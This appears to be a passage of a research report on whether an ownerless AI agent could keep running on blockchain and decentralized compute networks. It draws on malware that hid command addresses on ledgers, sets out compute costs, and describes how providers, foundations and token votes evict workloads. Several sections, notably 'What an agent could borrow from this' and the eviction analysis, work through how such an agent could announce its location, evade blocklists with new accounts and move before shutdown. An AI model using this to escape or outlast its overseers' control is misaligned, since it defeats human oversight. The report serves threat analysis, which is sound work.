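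Nobody can alter the code of such a contract, but that code can let a particular wallet change data the contract stores. Magee, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *New Group on the Block*, explain that UNC5142 used this to replace a web address or decryption key without editing every hacked site again. A typical change cost between $0.25 and $1.50 in network fees, and a wallet's initial funding was enough for several hundred changes.

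By June 2025, Magee and colleagues had identified about 14,000 web pages containing the group's script. They had seen no activity since late July and could not tell whether the group had stopped or changed its methods. Its contracts remain on the blockchain, but they are useful only while hacked pages send visitors to them, and the pages' owners can remove the script. The group also kept its fake messages and malware on ordinary services, including Cloudflare, GitHub and the file-sharing site MediaFire, which can delete them.

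Other criminals soon copied the technique. *Smargaft Harnesses EtherHiding for Stealthy C2 Hosting* (Alex.Turing and Acey9, 2024) described a botnet that flooded websites with traffic and stored its command server's address on the same blockchain. The paper called the on-chain address "irremovable", which was true of the blockchain entry, but a hosting company could still disconnect the server at that address.

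### A North Korean group adopts it

A North Korean group that Google calls UNC5342 began using EtherHiding in February 2025. Its members posed as recruiters and offered jobs to software developers, especially those working with cryptocurrency. During fake interviews, they asked the developers to download coding-test files that contained malware. *DPRK Adopts EtherHiding* (Kojusner, Wallace and Dobson, 2025) reports that this was the first time Google had seen a government-backed group use EtherHiding.

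The first piece of malware fetched a second from a contract on BNB Smart Chain, and the second fetched a third from transactions on Ethereum. This channel helped the group steal cryptocurrency. The group changed the contract more than 20 times in four months, at an average cost of $1.37 per change, or about $30 in total.

In this case the ledgers stored working programs as well as directions. But the third program still received its orders from an ordinary command server, and the password-stealing program that came with it sent stolen data to another server and a private Telegram chat. The hosting companies and Telegram could therefore interrupt the operation, even though nobody could delete the programs from the ledgers.

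### More groups and more blockchains

By September 2026, Chainalysis' *EtherHiding & Blockchain Dead Drops* (2026) had identified more than 15 campaigns of this kind. Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, attributed most of the activity to government-backed groups, including North Korean and Iranian ones. It also reported that activity had risen 440% since the release of powerful Chinese open-weight models that do not refuse to write malicious code. The models may have contributed to the rise, but the timing does not prove it, because the technique was already spreading and Google had published detailed accounts of how it worked. According to Chainalysis, attackers gain durability from the technique rather than greater destructive power.

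Attackers also use a wider range of blockchains than before. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI is helping hackers hide malware instructions on blockchains*, names Bitcoin, BNB Chain and Polygon, and Raghuprasad adds TRON and Solana. GlassWorm, which researchers found in October 2025 in add-ons for programmers' text editors, read its server addresses from short memos attached to Solana transactions, which can cost a small fraction of a cent each. Netskope, a security company, counted eight unrelated malware families on three blockchains, plus another attack, on shared software packages, in August 2026.

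Aeternum, which appeared in early 2026, seems to have gone further than earlier malware. According to *Aeternum C2*, a forum post by VPN_Expert_Nico (2026) about a report by the security company Qrator Labs, it stored encrypted commands on Polygon instead of the address of a server that would issue them. If so, the botnet had no command server for defenders to seize. But Aeternum was a loader, a program that installs other malware, so it still needed a source for that malware.

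### The canister that went offline

The Internet Computer is a blockchain network whose smart contracts, called canisters, can serve web pages directly. In March 2026 the criminal group TeamPCP used a canister as a dead drop, a place where malware collects its orders. On 19 March the group added password-stealing code to official releases of Trivy, a tool for checking software for security flaws. A day later a worm began spreading through npm, a site where programmers share JavaScript packages.

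*TeamPCP deploys CanisterWorm on NPM following Trivy compromise* (Eriksen, 2026) reported that TeamPCP used stolen login tokens to publish infected versions of other people's packages, 28 of them in under a minute. Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, thought the group had used AI to write the tool that spread the malware. The Hacker News (2026) later put the total at 141 infected releases of more than 66 packages.

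On each infected machine, a program requested a web address from the canister about every 50 minutes, then downloaded and ran whatever was there. The canister returned a link to a YouTube video when the group wanted the program to stay idle. Over the following weekend, TeamPCP used the canister to distribute code that erased data on machines set to Iran's time zone or Farsi. The code was available only briefly, and Eriksen told Krebs on Security (2026) that there was no reliable way to know whether it had destroyed anything.

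According to Eriksen's first report, the canister had "no single takedown point", but it went offline two days later, on Sunday 22 March. "It wasn't as reliable/untouchable as they expected," Eriksen wrote in an email quoted in Creative Collaboration's *Self-propagating malware poisons open source software and wipes Iran-based machines* (2026), a repost of an Ars Technica article.

The public accounts do not establish who took the canister offline or how, but the most likely explanation is a block at the public gateway run by DFINITY, the Swiss foundation behind the Internet Computer. The infected machines did not run Internet Computer software, so they reached the canister through this gateway. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) lists the canister's gateway address as a sign of infection. DFINITY's *CODE OF CONDUCT icp0.io (ic0.app) BOUNDARY NODES* bans various kinds of content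 at the gateway, and its *Appealing a Violation of the Code of Conduct* tells the owners of blocked canisters how to object.

DFINITY may not need a network vote to block the canister at the gateways. When somebody proposed blocking a different canister there, the network's software classified the proposal, *Blacklist canister*, as "non-actionable" because it would not change the protocol. DFINITY also has a practical reason to act on complaints. In *raw.icp0.o and icp0.io listed in Spamhaus DBL*, it told developers that Spamhaus had put the gateway's domains on a blocklist, which could make filters block every canister that used them.

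If DFINITY blocked only the gateway address, the canister may have kept running. Krebs on Security noted that canisters remain reachable as long as their operators pay the fees. A later section explains how the Internet Computer is governed and who can remove a canister. Either way, the infected machines could no longer reach the canister, because they had only the gateway's address. TeamPCP remained active, and by July the FBI was warning of newer worms from the group.

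### RPC providers as a chokepoint

Defenders have had little success against ledger entries and much more against the services around them.

| Case | Published cost per message | What defenders could not delete | What others removed or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glupteba | None | Server addresses on Bitcoin | Google accounts and files; command servers |
| UNC5142 | $0.25 to $1.50 | Contracts on BNB Smart Chain | No removal figures published; site owners could delete the scripts |
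| UNC5342 | $1.37 on average | Programs on BNB Smart Chain and Ethereum | Access through some data services |
| CanisterWorm | None | Possibly the canister | Access to the canister; infected Trivy releases |

UNC5142's script read the blockchain through an RPC provider. The North Korean malware used blockchain explorers, websites that let people search a ledger and answer requests from software. Kojusner and colleagues point out that both groups used "permissioned services to interact with permissionless blockchains". The companies that run those services can refuse requests for a particular contract or close the account that makes them. They can also see the IP address behind each request, even though the blockchain doesn't record the request.

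When Google contacted the services the North Korean group was using, some acted quickly and several never responded. The malware queried several explorers at once and needed only one to answer, so a block by one company would have achieved little. CanisterWorm was more vulnerable to a single block because its only route was through DFINITY's gateway.

Running a full node would remove the need for these companies. Kojusner and colleagues had not seen either group do so, and explain that a full node takes a long time to set up, uses a lot of resources and is easy to notice. These drawbacks are serious for a program hidden on somebody's laptop, but less so for an agent that openly rents a server.

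Companies can also block the requests on their own networks. Raghuprasad recommends watching for machines that send unexpected requests to blockchain services, and Netskope considers such a request suspicious if it comes from a program other than a browser or wallet. A company that does not use cryptocurrency could block all these services with little disruption. A provider that rents machines to the public would find that harder, because its customers may have good reasons to use a blockchain.

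Defenders can also use the ledger. Anyone with a copy of the malware can usually find out where it looks for messages and how it decodes them, then read each new server address as soon as it appears. Defenders can immediately ask for the server's removal, but the operator can publish another address for about a dollar. The operator usually has the advantage as long as new servers are easy to get.

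### What an agent could borrow from this

An agent could use a ledger entry to tell customers or other copies of itself where it was running. If it moved every day and each update cost what UNC5142 paid, it would spend between $91 and $548 a year. An agent that can already pay for its own computing could afford that. A .eth record does much the same job, and an agent doing lawful business would not need to disguise either one.

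Botnets had two other advantages, however. They ran on stolen machines, so when one owner cleaned an infected computer, thousands of others remained, and the operator paid for none of them. An agent that rented its machines would have to pay for every spare copy. Botnets also had human operators. Someone at Glupteba or UNC5342 noticed when a server disappeared, found another and signed the transaction that announced it. An ownerless agent would need a surviving copy that could do all of this and had access to the wallet's private key.

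### Why the model cannot run on the ledger

An agent would not need a server if its model could run inside a smart contract, but the cost is far too high. Ethereum measures computation in units called gas, and whoever sends a transaction pays for the gas it uses. Under the prices in force in late 2025, a multiplication used 5 units and an addition used 3. A language model does roughly one of each per parameter to produce a word fragment. For a small model with a billion parameters, that makes:

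1,000,000,000 × (5 + 3) = 8 billion gas per fragment

At that time a block could hold 60 million gas, and the network added one every 12 seconds. A single fragment would fill 133 blocks and take about 27 minutes, leaving no room for other transactions. The agent could produce 54 fragments a day, while Bollinger and colleagues estimated 5 million for a very active agent. At a billionth of an ether (Ethereum's own token) per unit of gas, each fragment would cost 8 ether, or $16,000 with ether at $2,000. Reading the weights from the contract's storage would cost extra. Even if Ethereum's capacity grew tenfold, each fragment would still take nearly three minutes.

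Reading from a contract is free because only one node runs the computation, and in principle that node could also run a model. But its operator could refuse, like any ordinary host, and operators usually limit how much computation they will do for a free request.

Storing a model on a blockchain is possible but slow. *Toward Uncensorable, Anonymous and Private Access Over Satoshi Blockchains* (Recabarren and Carbunar, 2022) describes a way to store data of any size on a blockchain like Bitcoin's. However, Bitcoin can add at most about 4 megabytes every ten minutes, so the 500-gigabyte model from the previous section would take about 2.4 years to store, even if nobody else used the network.

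The Internet Computer has more room than Ethereum because only a group of its nodes repeats each canister's work. Even so, in *Cannot upgrade my dApp* (2025), a developer could no longer reliably install a "weighty" program of about 11 megabytes after a network upgrade. This is one developer's report, not a measured limit, and a canister can hold data separately from its program. But the billion-parameter model would take up about 500 megabytes at 4 bits per parameter, about 45 times the size of that program, and agents normally use far larger models.

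## What decentralized compute networks can run, 2020 to 2026

A blockchain can't run a large language model, so an agent has to rent processors elsewhere. Several networks rent them out for tokens. Akash, whose blockchain launched in 2020, lets independent providers rent out graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. At its current prices, a small model would cost an agent a few hundred dollars a month to run, and the best open-weight model would cost tens of thousands.

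### How a tenant rents a GPU on Akash

The customer, called a tenant, writes a file specifying the container to run (a package with a program and everything it needs), the processors, memory and storage it requires, and the most the tenant will pay. Akash's *Deployments & Lifecycle* explains that submitting this file opens an order on the blockchain, and providers bid on it. When the tenant accepts a bid, the blockchain records a lease and the provider starts the container on its own servers.

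Akash's *Decentralized Compute Marketplace* describes a ledger that records the request, the bids, the lease and the payments. The tenant sends the job file to the provider over a private connection, so an outsider could see which provider an account is renting from but could not read the file. The tenant can later change the software in the container but not the hardware, so an agent would need a new lease to run a model that requires more hardware.

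Tenants pay from a deposit held in escrow, which they now fund in Akash's newer token, ACT. The provider earns a little of the deposit with each new block and can withdraw what it is owed at any time. According to Akash's documentation, a provider may close the lease if the deposit reaches zero. The tenant can add to the deposit at any time and gets back whatever is left when the job ends.

The deposit determines how long an agent could run without adding money. At Akash's prices in late November 2026, $500 would pay for one RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, for 58 days, or for eight H100s, which are common data-center cards, for 23 hours.

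Akash (2026) confirmed in November that it would move from its own blockchain to Solana. The move will take 24 months and follows a vote with 97% approval, according to Basis Desk's *Akash Network Approves 24-Month Migration to Solana* (2026). Tenants' tokens will convert one for one. An agent without an owner that rented through the old blockchain would probably have to update its software and exchange its tokens itself before the deadline.

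### Other networks, other things for sale

io.net and Nosana also run GPU marketplaces. Render began with graphics work for artists and studios, and Golem, one of the oldest of these projects, rents out general computing power. Phala specializes in machines with trusted execution environments, which a later section covers.

Other services sell a model's answers instead of renting out machines. Bittensor is a blockchain network divided into "subnets", each of which pays participants in tokens for a particular kind of work, such as answering requests to AI models. Venice.ai offers a simpler version of this service and requires no account.

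The projects' own figures for their size may overstate the computing power they can supply. io.net claimed more than 300,000 verified GPUs in early 2026, over 600 times as many as Akash lists. A registered GPU may be switched off, busy or too slow for the job, and it is unclear how many of io.net's GPUs had paying customers.

### How many GPUs Akash has

Akash's numbers are small enough to check against each other, and they have changed a lot.

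| Period | Providers | GPUs listed | GPUs in use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025, average | 63 | About 786 | About 197 | Calculated from the declines TokenPost reports |
| Early 2026, average | 58 | 334 | 84 | TokenPost, from the research firm Messari |
| June 2026 | 61 | 249 | 119 | indiebuidl, from Akash's data |
| Undated counter | 62 | 452 | Not given | Akash |

The early 2026 figures come from TokenPost, which also repeats Messari's utilization rate of 33.7%, although 84 of 334 is 25%. The June figures come from a blog post, indiebuidl's *Akash Network AKT*, and the undated ones from Akash's *Monetize Your Compute Infrastructure*. For 2025, Akash claimed more than 1,000 GPUs and an average utilization of 60%. The network may have had that many GPUs at its peak, but the 60% is hard to reconcile with Messari's data, which implies about 25% at the end of that year.

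The drop came during a general GPU shortage. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, and that GPUs for immediate rental had sold out. Providers who could rent out their machines on long contracts had less reason to list them on Akash.

Tenants also can't always get the GPUs that are listed. Nanos, Nishball and Patel tried to rent GPUs on Akash for a review of GPU clouds, as they describe in *Akash Network*. They couldn't get an H100 or H200, and they gave up on an RTX 4090 after a few hours without a bid. They concluded that Akash was "basically not ready for any workloads". That was one attempt. Akash now publishes an average H100 price based on recent bids, so supply has probably improved.

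The market is still tiny. Akash's revenue was about $4,950 a day in May 2026, up from $2,297 in February, according to a proposal to its voters cited by indiebuidl. Bollinger and colleagues estimated that a very active agent would spend $75 a day, so 66 such agents would spend as much each day as all of Akash's customers did in May.

### Data centers and homes

Most of the valuable hardware appears to be in data centers, though the precise split is hard to establish. In August 2026, Akash counted 222 A100s, an older data-center card, at seven providers, an average of about 32 each. That is far more than anyone is likely to keep at home. Akash's *Use Cases* also invites owners of "enterprise data center hardware" to become providers.

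Home users can join through Homenode, a newer program that Akash presents as a way to contribute a single powerful machine. It accepts only RTX 4090 and 5090 graphics cards and connects them to the market through a regional cluster. Akash's *Terms of Service* (2026) for Homenode require the card's owner to open an account with a name and email address, and allow the company to close the account without notice. Joining this way is therefore not permissionless, regardless of the underlying blockchain's rules.

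If a few refusals could make most of the data-center cards unavailable, an agent that needed one would have few alternatives. An agent that could run on a gaming card would have more, so an agent's options depend partly on how large a model it needs.

### How much memory a model needs

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the GPUs' memory. The minimum is:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

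Developers often compress weights to 4 bits per parameter, or half a byte. A model with 30 billion parameters then takes up 15 GB and fits on one RTX 4090, which has 24 GB of memory. The remaining 9 GB is for working memory, which mostly stores the model's intermediate results for the text it has processed and generated so far, and so grows with the length of the task.

A trillion-parameter model that takes up 500 GB would fit on seven 80 GB cards, with 60 GB left for working memory. An eighth card would raise that to 140 GB, and data-center servers usually have eight cards.

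The best open-weight model in December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is larger still. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same benchmark score. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

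Kimi's launch post describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with further training. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* lists K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, of which the model uses 104 billion for each word fragment. Most of its layers, the successive stages of the calculation, contain 896 small networks called experts, and the model uses 16 of them for each fragment. This greatly reduces the calculation but not the memory needed, because the next fragment may need different experts.

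At exactly 4 bits per parameter, K3 would be 1.4 terabytes (TB). Thunder Compute, a GPU rental company, puts its actual size at about 1.56 TB, partly because Moonshot left some parts of the model uncompressed, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. Twenty H100s would barely hold the model, while three full servers, with 24 H100s in total, would leave 360 GB for working memory. Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors, presumably so that the model can answer many customers quickly.

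### What that costs per month

Akash's *GPU Rental Pricing* gave these average prices on 25 November 2026. The monthly figures assume 730 hours and cover the GPUs only.

| Model, at about 4 bits per parameter | GPUs | Price per GPU-hour | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | One RTX 3090 (24 GB) | $0.16 | $117 |
| 30 billion parameters | One RTX 4090 (24 GB) | $0.36 | $263 |
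| 1 trillion parameters | Eight A100s (80 GB each) | $1.67 | $9,753 |
| 1 trillion parameters | Eight H100s (80 GB each) | $2.73 | $15,943 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 H100s (80 GB each) | $2.73 | $47,830 |

Akash is cheaper than the big clouds but not always the cheapest option. In a comparison by Akash, an H200 cost $3.85 an hour on its own network, $7.91 at AWS and $10.60 at Microsoft's Azure. The same page cites a price-comparison site that found an H200 elsewhere for $1.41.

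Even an agent with $47,830 a month might not be able to rent what K3.1 Pro needs without asking someone for access or a quote. A single server with eight Nvidia B300 cards would hold the model easily, but Akash lists no price for the B300, and customers have to request access to cards like that. Akash offers reserved clusters with fast connections between servers, but customers have to ask for a quote. A tenant could try to lease three H100 servers from one provider and link them over its ordinary network, but that would be slower, and the provider would need to have 24 H100s free at the same time.

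The trillion-parameter model is more realistic, though only a few agents could run it at the same time. If all 222 A100s that Akash counted in August were free, had 80 GB each and were installed in groups of eight, they could run 27 copies.

For a single agent, buying K3's output is far cheaper than renting machines to run it. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, according to SemiAnalysis, so 5 million tokens a day would cost about $2,280 a month, plus a smaller charge for input. Renting 24 H100s costs about 21 times as much, because one agent would leave them idle most of the time. Unless the agent could share the machines with other agents or sell the spare capacity, it would have a strong financial reason to depend on somebody else's server.

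### Splitting one model across many homes

Gaming cards offer memory at a much lower price than data-center cards. On Akash, a gigabyte costs about 3.4 cents an hour on an H100 and 0.7 cents on an RTX 3090. If strangers could pool enough home cards to run a very large model, an agent would not need a data center.

Petals, a research project released in 2022, ran large language models on volunteers' GPUs. Each volunteer's machine held some of the model's layers and passed its results to the machine holding the next ones. Petals ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, at a reported speed of about one word fragment per second. It later reached up to six per second with a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. These speeds are tolerable for a chat but slow for an agent that writes thousands of fragments before it acts.

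Kimi K3 would be much harder to split this way. It has 93 layers, which average about 17 GB each, so a home card with 24 or 32 GB could hold only one. The chain would need 93 machines. If each handover took 50 milliseconds, a plausible delay between homes some distance apart, the time for one fragment would be:

93 × 0.05 seconds = 4.65 seconds

That is about 18,600 fragments a day. A piece of reasoning 10,000 fragments long would take 13 hours, excluding computation time.

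Faster home internet would help little, because the main result each layer passes on is only 7,168 numbers, or about 14 kilobytes at two bytes each, which takes almost no time to send. Most of the delay comes from the distance and the equipment along the way. GPUs inside one server avoid this delay because they exchange data over direct links in microseconds.

The chain could work on many requests at once, with each machine handling a different one. With about 270 requests running in parallel, it could in principle produce the 5 million fragments a day that a very active agent uses. That would suit an agent with hundreds of separate small jobs, but a single long task would still be slow. A small model could also generate several likely fragments ahead for the large one to check in a single pass. If each pass produced four fragments on average, the 13 hours would fall to a little over three.

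Home machines also go offline. If each of the 93 were online 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 93 would be online at once only 39% of the time (0.99^93). Petals could route around a missing machine if another one held the same layers, but spare copies add to the cost.

Splitting across machines works better for medium-sized models. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 35 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits on two 24 GB cards. Two homes with one card each, 50 milliseconds apart, could produce at most ten tokens a second. One provider with both cards in the same machine could run the model faster, for about $526 a month at Akash's RTX 4090 price.

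### Why training is easier to spread out

In *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, Brukhman (2026) argues that independent contributors training models outside corporate data centers are catching up faster than either the United States or China. Brukhman is an investor, and the forecast is optimistic. Even if it is right, a network that can train a model may not be able to run it at a useful speed.

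Training can tolerate long gaps between messages from one machine to another. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on servers across three continents. Each site had a complete copy of the model and trained it on different text. The sites combined their changes about once every 100 steps, so a slow connection delayed them only occasionally. Text generation has no such gaps, because each fragment depends on the one before it. INTELLECT-1's sites used data-center servers with eight H100s each, not home computers.

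Distributed training could still help an ownerless agent by producing open-weight models that no single company had decided to release. To use one, the agent would need a provider whose machines could hold the whole model, or a seller already running it.

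## Who can evict a workload from a decentralized compute network

An agent that rented a machine able to hold its model would depend on the provider to keep that machine running. On Akash, a provider can end the job within seconds, but the agent can then look for another. On the Internet Computer, no single node operator can remove a program, but a vote of token holders can remove it from every machine at once.

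### Closing a bid on Akash

An Akash lease begins when a tenant accepts a provider's bid, and the provider can end it by closing that bid. According to Akash Network's *Lease Management*, this takes one signed transaction. The provider's software then stops the tenant's container and frees the hardware.

When an Akash provider evicts a workload, the tenant stops paying, and Akash Network tells providers that they get back the deposit they put up with their bid. The provider gives up only the rent it would have earned, which is less than $9 a day for one RTX 4090, whereas a Filecoin provider that deletes a file early loses collateral.

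The provider also chooses one of four reason codes:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 10000 | The workload or its environment is unstable |
| 10001 | The provider planned to retire the hardware |
| 10002 | Unspecified provider reason |
| 10003 | The tenant did not send the job file in time |

None of the codes mentions a breach of the provider's rules or the law. A provider that evicted a tenant for sending spam would probably choose 10002, the code Akash uses in its example. Outsiders therefore can't use the codes to count evictions for misconduct.

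In June 2026, Akash finished work on showing tenants why a lease closed. Akash Network's *Lease Termination Reasons* (2024) explains that tenants usually blamed the provider, even when their money had run out or their own software had failed. But a tenant who sees "unspecified provider reason" still can't tell whether the next provider is likely to object too.

A provider can end a lease by closing its bid, but it cannot close the tenant's deployment, which is the tenant's standing request for a machine. Closing the bid pauses the deployment, and the unspent deposit stays in escrow until the tenant closes the deployment or reopens bidding. The tenant has to reopen bidding by hand, although the blockchain does this automatically when the tenant is the one who ends the lease. An agent whose only copy was on that machine could neither close the deployment nor reopen bidding, so its unspent deposit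 would stay in escrow.

### Notice before an eviction

According to Akash Network's *Resource Reclamation*, providers sometimes need to repair or move their hardware, and tenants could lose data when a lease ended without warning. To address this, Akash completed a change on 11 June 2026 that lets providers and tenants agree on a notice period, called a reclamation window.

A provider and a tenant can agree on a notice window of one hour to 30 days. A tenant may require a minimum, and the blockchain then rejects bids from providers that offer less. To end a lease with a notice window, the provider must announce the closure and wait until the window ends. The tenant keeps paying the full rate and can leave at any time. If the tenant's deposit runs out, the lease ends immediately. If the two sides have not agreed on a window, the provider can still close the lease without notice.

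AWS also gives 30 days' notice when it ends a contract without cause, but it can suspend a customer immediately for a security risk. Akash's rules have no such exception, so the blockchain would reject an early closure even if the tenant were attacking a website.

The provider could stop the attack anyway by disconnecting its own servers, which run the container. The lease would then stay active on the blockchain with nothing running. Akash Network already warns providers that, after a communication failure, the leases on the blockchain can differ from what is running. Payments would presumably continue, since they depend on the lease. An agent with a $500 deposit on eight H100s would lose all of it in 23 hours unless a copy of the agent running elsewhere closed the lease.

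If the provider honored the notice period, even an hour would be useful, because the agent could save its memory elsewhere and rent a second machine before the first one stopped. At one gigabit per second, a 15-gigabyte model takes two minutes to download, but a 500-gigabyte model takes more than an hour, so an agent using the larger model would want more notice.

### What Akash providers refuse to run

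Akash's blockchain matches orders with bids by hardware and price, and does not record what the software will do. According to Akash Network, the provider learns which software image (the packaged program a container starts from) the tenant wants to run only after the tenant has accepted its bid and sent the job file. A provider with rules about software therefore has to accept a tenant first and evict it later if its software breaks the rules.

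Akash has published a script that providers can use to evict workloads. Every five minutes it compares the name of each tenant's container image with a list written by the provider, and closes the bid for any match. The script's examples were PacketStream and Traffmonetizer, two programs that pay people to share their internet connections. A tenant running either one would be selling strangers the use of the provider's connection, and complaints about those strangers would go to the provider.

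Akash Network calls the script "suboptimal", partly because the provider's software has to restart after each closure. The script also checks only the image's name, so it would miss the same program under a different name. IPFS gateways had a similar problem when they blocked a file by its identifier and someone republished the file under a new one.

Providers can also set broader rules. Akash Network's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists a breach of the provider's terms of service as one possible reason for a closed lease, since "each provider can choose what workload they allow". The same answer suggests trying a different provider and asking the first one for the exact reason on the chat service Discord. A tenant can therefore avoid one provider's objection by following Akash's ordinary troubleshooting advice.

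A shared blocklist would make it harder for an evicted workload to move to another provider. *Provider Content Moderation* (Murty, 2024) proposed tools for Akash providers that could include a database of "known offensive applications by region". Community contributors would build the database, and each provider could edit its own version. Murty's stated aim was to protect providers' companies and brands. The plan was still a draft when last updated in July 2025, with completion due on 31 December 2026.

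The database might work well against bandwidth-sharing programs, because every customer of such a service installs the same software. An agent would be harder to list, because its container might hold only a popular open-weight model and a standard program for running it, which many lawful customers also use. Providers would have to recognize the agent by something else, such as the account that pays for the lease, but anyone can create a new account on a permissionless blockchain.

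### Networks that hold someone responsible

Phala Cloud, the rental service run by the TEE specialist Phala, treats customers much as an ordinary cloud company does. Under Phala's *Terms and Conditions of Use* (2025), customers declare that they are at least 18 and legally able to enter into a contract, which an agent without an owner could not truthfully do.

Hashforest Technology LLC, which operates the service, may remove anything that breaks its terms or the law, or that might cause harm. It can also suspend or delete an account without notice if the customer seriously or repeatedly breaks the rules, or if a court orders it to. A customer who thinks this was a mistake can appeal by email.

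Some of Phala's rules cover things an agent might do routinely. The examples of harmful conduct in its terms include spamming and scraping (automatically copying) content that the customer does not own. The terms also forbid jobs meant mainly to earn tokens from other networks, unless Phala gives written permission. An agent that paid its rent by answering requests on Bittensor could break that rule without harming anyone.

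Phala states that it does not access data inside its TEEs, so it would probably learn of a violation from a complaint or from activity visible outside the machine. It could stop everything the agent rented through the service by closing the account, without having to identify the offending program. The agent would then have to find another company or network.

Ratio1, a smaller compute network, instead checks the identities of the people who supply the machines. Its builders, Damian, Bleotiu and colleagues (2025), argue in *Ratio1* that AWS can and will suspend an account for hosting illegal content or launching an attack. They write that in the decentralized projects they looked at, it is "unclear what really happens with illegal actions" once the harm is done. They have a commercial reason to criticize competitors, but Akash's reason codes leave the same uncertainty because they do not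 record misconduct.

Ratio1 can deactivate node operators who don't meet its standards. Each operator needs a license, recorded as a token on a blockchain and linked to a verified identity, and a machine without a valid license won't start. Damian and colleagues compare the operators to ride-sharing drivers, who use their own cars but must pass background checks.

Ratio1 can discipline an operator who knowingly hosts something illegal by deactivating that operator. This might not stop the job, because the network is designed to move work to other machines when one leaves. To stop the job, Ratio1 would also have to prevent the remaining operators from running it.

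### Nintendo's complaint to the Internet Computer

The Internet Computer runs each canister on a group of machines belonging to independent node operators. If one machine drops out, the others keep running the canister. People who lock up ICP, the network's token, can vote on how the network runs, including on proposals to delete a canister.

On 27 November 2021 someone uploaded a canister to the Internet Computer that let visitors play Super Mario 64 in a web browser. On 6 December a node operator told DFINITY, the foundation behind the network, that it had received a copyright notice from Nintendo asking for the game's removal. The network's wiki dates the case to February 2022, but the forum posts about it are from December 2021.

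DFINITY's *Nintendo Incident* explains how Nintendo chose that operator. A Nintendo bot traced the game to a data center that housed one of the network's boundary nodes, which pass web requests to canisters and return the replies. Nintendo used the node's IP address to identify its operator. The complaint therefore went to the operator of a machine that delivered the game, who may or may not also have had a machine running it.

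The operator could not delete the canister. It could switch off its own machine and lose the rewards the network pays for running it, but the game would stay on the other machines. Like anyone else, it could also ask token holders to delete the canister.

DFINITY decided to put the canister's removal to a vote. In *Upcoming proposal and discussion on content moderation*, alexa.smith (2021) announced that the proposal would follow within hours and that the foundation planned to abstain. The network had nearly 400 machines in use at the time, and alexa.smith warned that operators who received legal notices might withdraw theirs, which could make the network less stable.

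Many token holders objected to the speed of the vote. In the discussion on content moderation, some said they had not seen the notice and did not know which country's law applied. Others thought that deleting the game would encourage people to upload more copies. One supporter of removal argued that the network did not have enough machines in enough countries to take a strong stand against censorship.

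The supporters' main practical concern was what Nintendo might do next. A DFINITY employee, giving a personal opinion, argued that Nintendo could bypass the node operators and send notices to the data centers housing their machines. The data centers could then unplug the American machines over several weeks, and perhaps others in friendly countries, without Nintendo going to court. The employee didn't think a clear copyright case was worth that risk.

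Some token holders suggested that Nintendo should buy ICP, submit its own proposal and vote for it. *Proposal for guidelines upon receipt of DMCA notices* describes this as a chance to bring a large company into the network's governance. (The DMCA is the US law under which copyright holders ask online services to remove material.) Others replied that Nintendo already had a working legal process and no reason to adopt a new one. Some also worried that a rich company could buy enough votes to delete anything it disliked.

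Early in the vote, one participant reported 5.2 million votes for deletion and 6,200 against. Another said that deletion needed a majority and at least 9.3 million votes in favor. The developer removed the game before the vote ended. DFINITY had planned to abstain, but it then voted against deletion so that the empty canister would survive, as it announced in the discussion on content moderation.

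The vote therefore did not establish whether token holders would delete a program against its developer's wishes, but it showed that DFINITY had enough votes to be confident of blocking a deletion. Whether an agent in a canister was deleted would depend on the foundation's opinion as well as the majority's.

Deletion would also have been permanent. A vote to remove a canister destroys any data it holds along with its code. Token holders worried about canisters that contained valuable digital collectibles, and an agent that kept its memory in a canister could lose it the same way. DFINITY said it was researching a way to suspend canisters, so that a mistake would be reversible.

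Even if the vote had succeeded, the developer could have uploaded the game again for a minimum fee of 2 trillion cycles, the network's prepaid computing units, which cost less than $3 at the time. DFINITY admitted that this would probably become "a game of whack-a-mole". Token holders meanwhile raised the minimum voting period to four days, which allowed more time for discussion but made any later deletion slower.

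### Blocking a canister at the boundary nodes

After the Nintendo case, the community favored letting boundary node operators decide what to deliver. A boundary node that refuses requests for a canister leaves the program and its data intact. An operator could also follow local law, for example by blocking a gambling site for visitors in Switzerland while delivering it elsewhere.

DFINITY ran the nine boundary nodes, which were in California, Texas, France, Amsterdam and Singapore, and wrote a code of conduct for them. DFINITY's *Boundary Nodes* presented the code as a response to the Nintendo case. Forum users who asked there why the code had not needed a token-holder vote were referred to the earlier community discussion. DFINITY had in effect replaced a public vote with its own decision, although that decision affected only its own gateways.

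The code lets DFINITY filter content at its "sole discretion". DFINITY does not notify the person who controls a blocked canister, because it has no way to identify or contact them. Visitors see a message about a policy violation, and software receives error code 451. According to a post quoted in *Agent Read state with status 451*, the first canisters blocked included obvious phishing sites, which could have caused DFINITY to lose its whole domain.

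An agent might notice a block only when its customers stopped arriving. It could appeal, but the process assumes a responsible person. The form DFINITY describes requires applicants to pass a test proving they are human, and those contesting a copyright notice must also accept the jurisdiction of a US court.

A canister blocked at DFINITY's gateways can still be reached in other ways. The Internet Computer Wiki's *Content Filtering via Boundary Nodes* explains that the filter applies only to ordinary web requests, so it does not stop programs that use the Internet Computer's own protocol. It also names two projects, DSCVR and distrikt, that ran gateways under their own domains. An agent's customers could use another such gateway if they knew its address and its operator was willing to serve the canister.

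The malware canister that TeamPCP used in March 2026 is a more recent test. Wiz's *Trivy Compromised* (2026) reports that the group released its altered version of Trivy at 17:43 UTC on 19 March, that the canister had begun distributing malicious code by 13:15 on 22 March, and that it displayed the message "Unavailable Due to Policy Violation" by 21:31 that evening.

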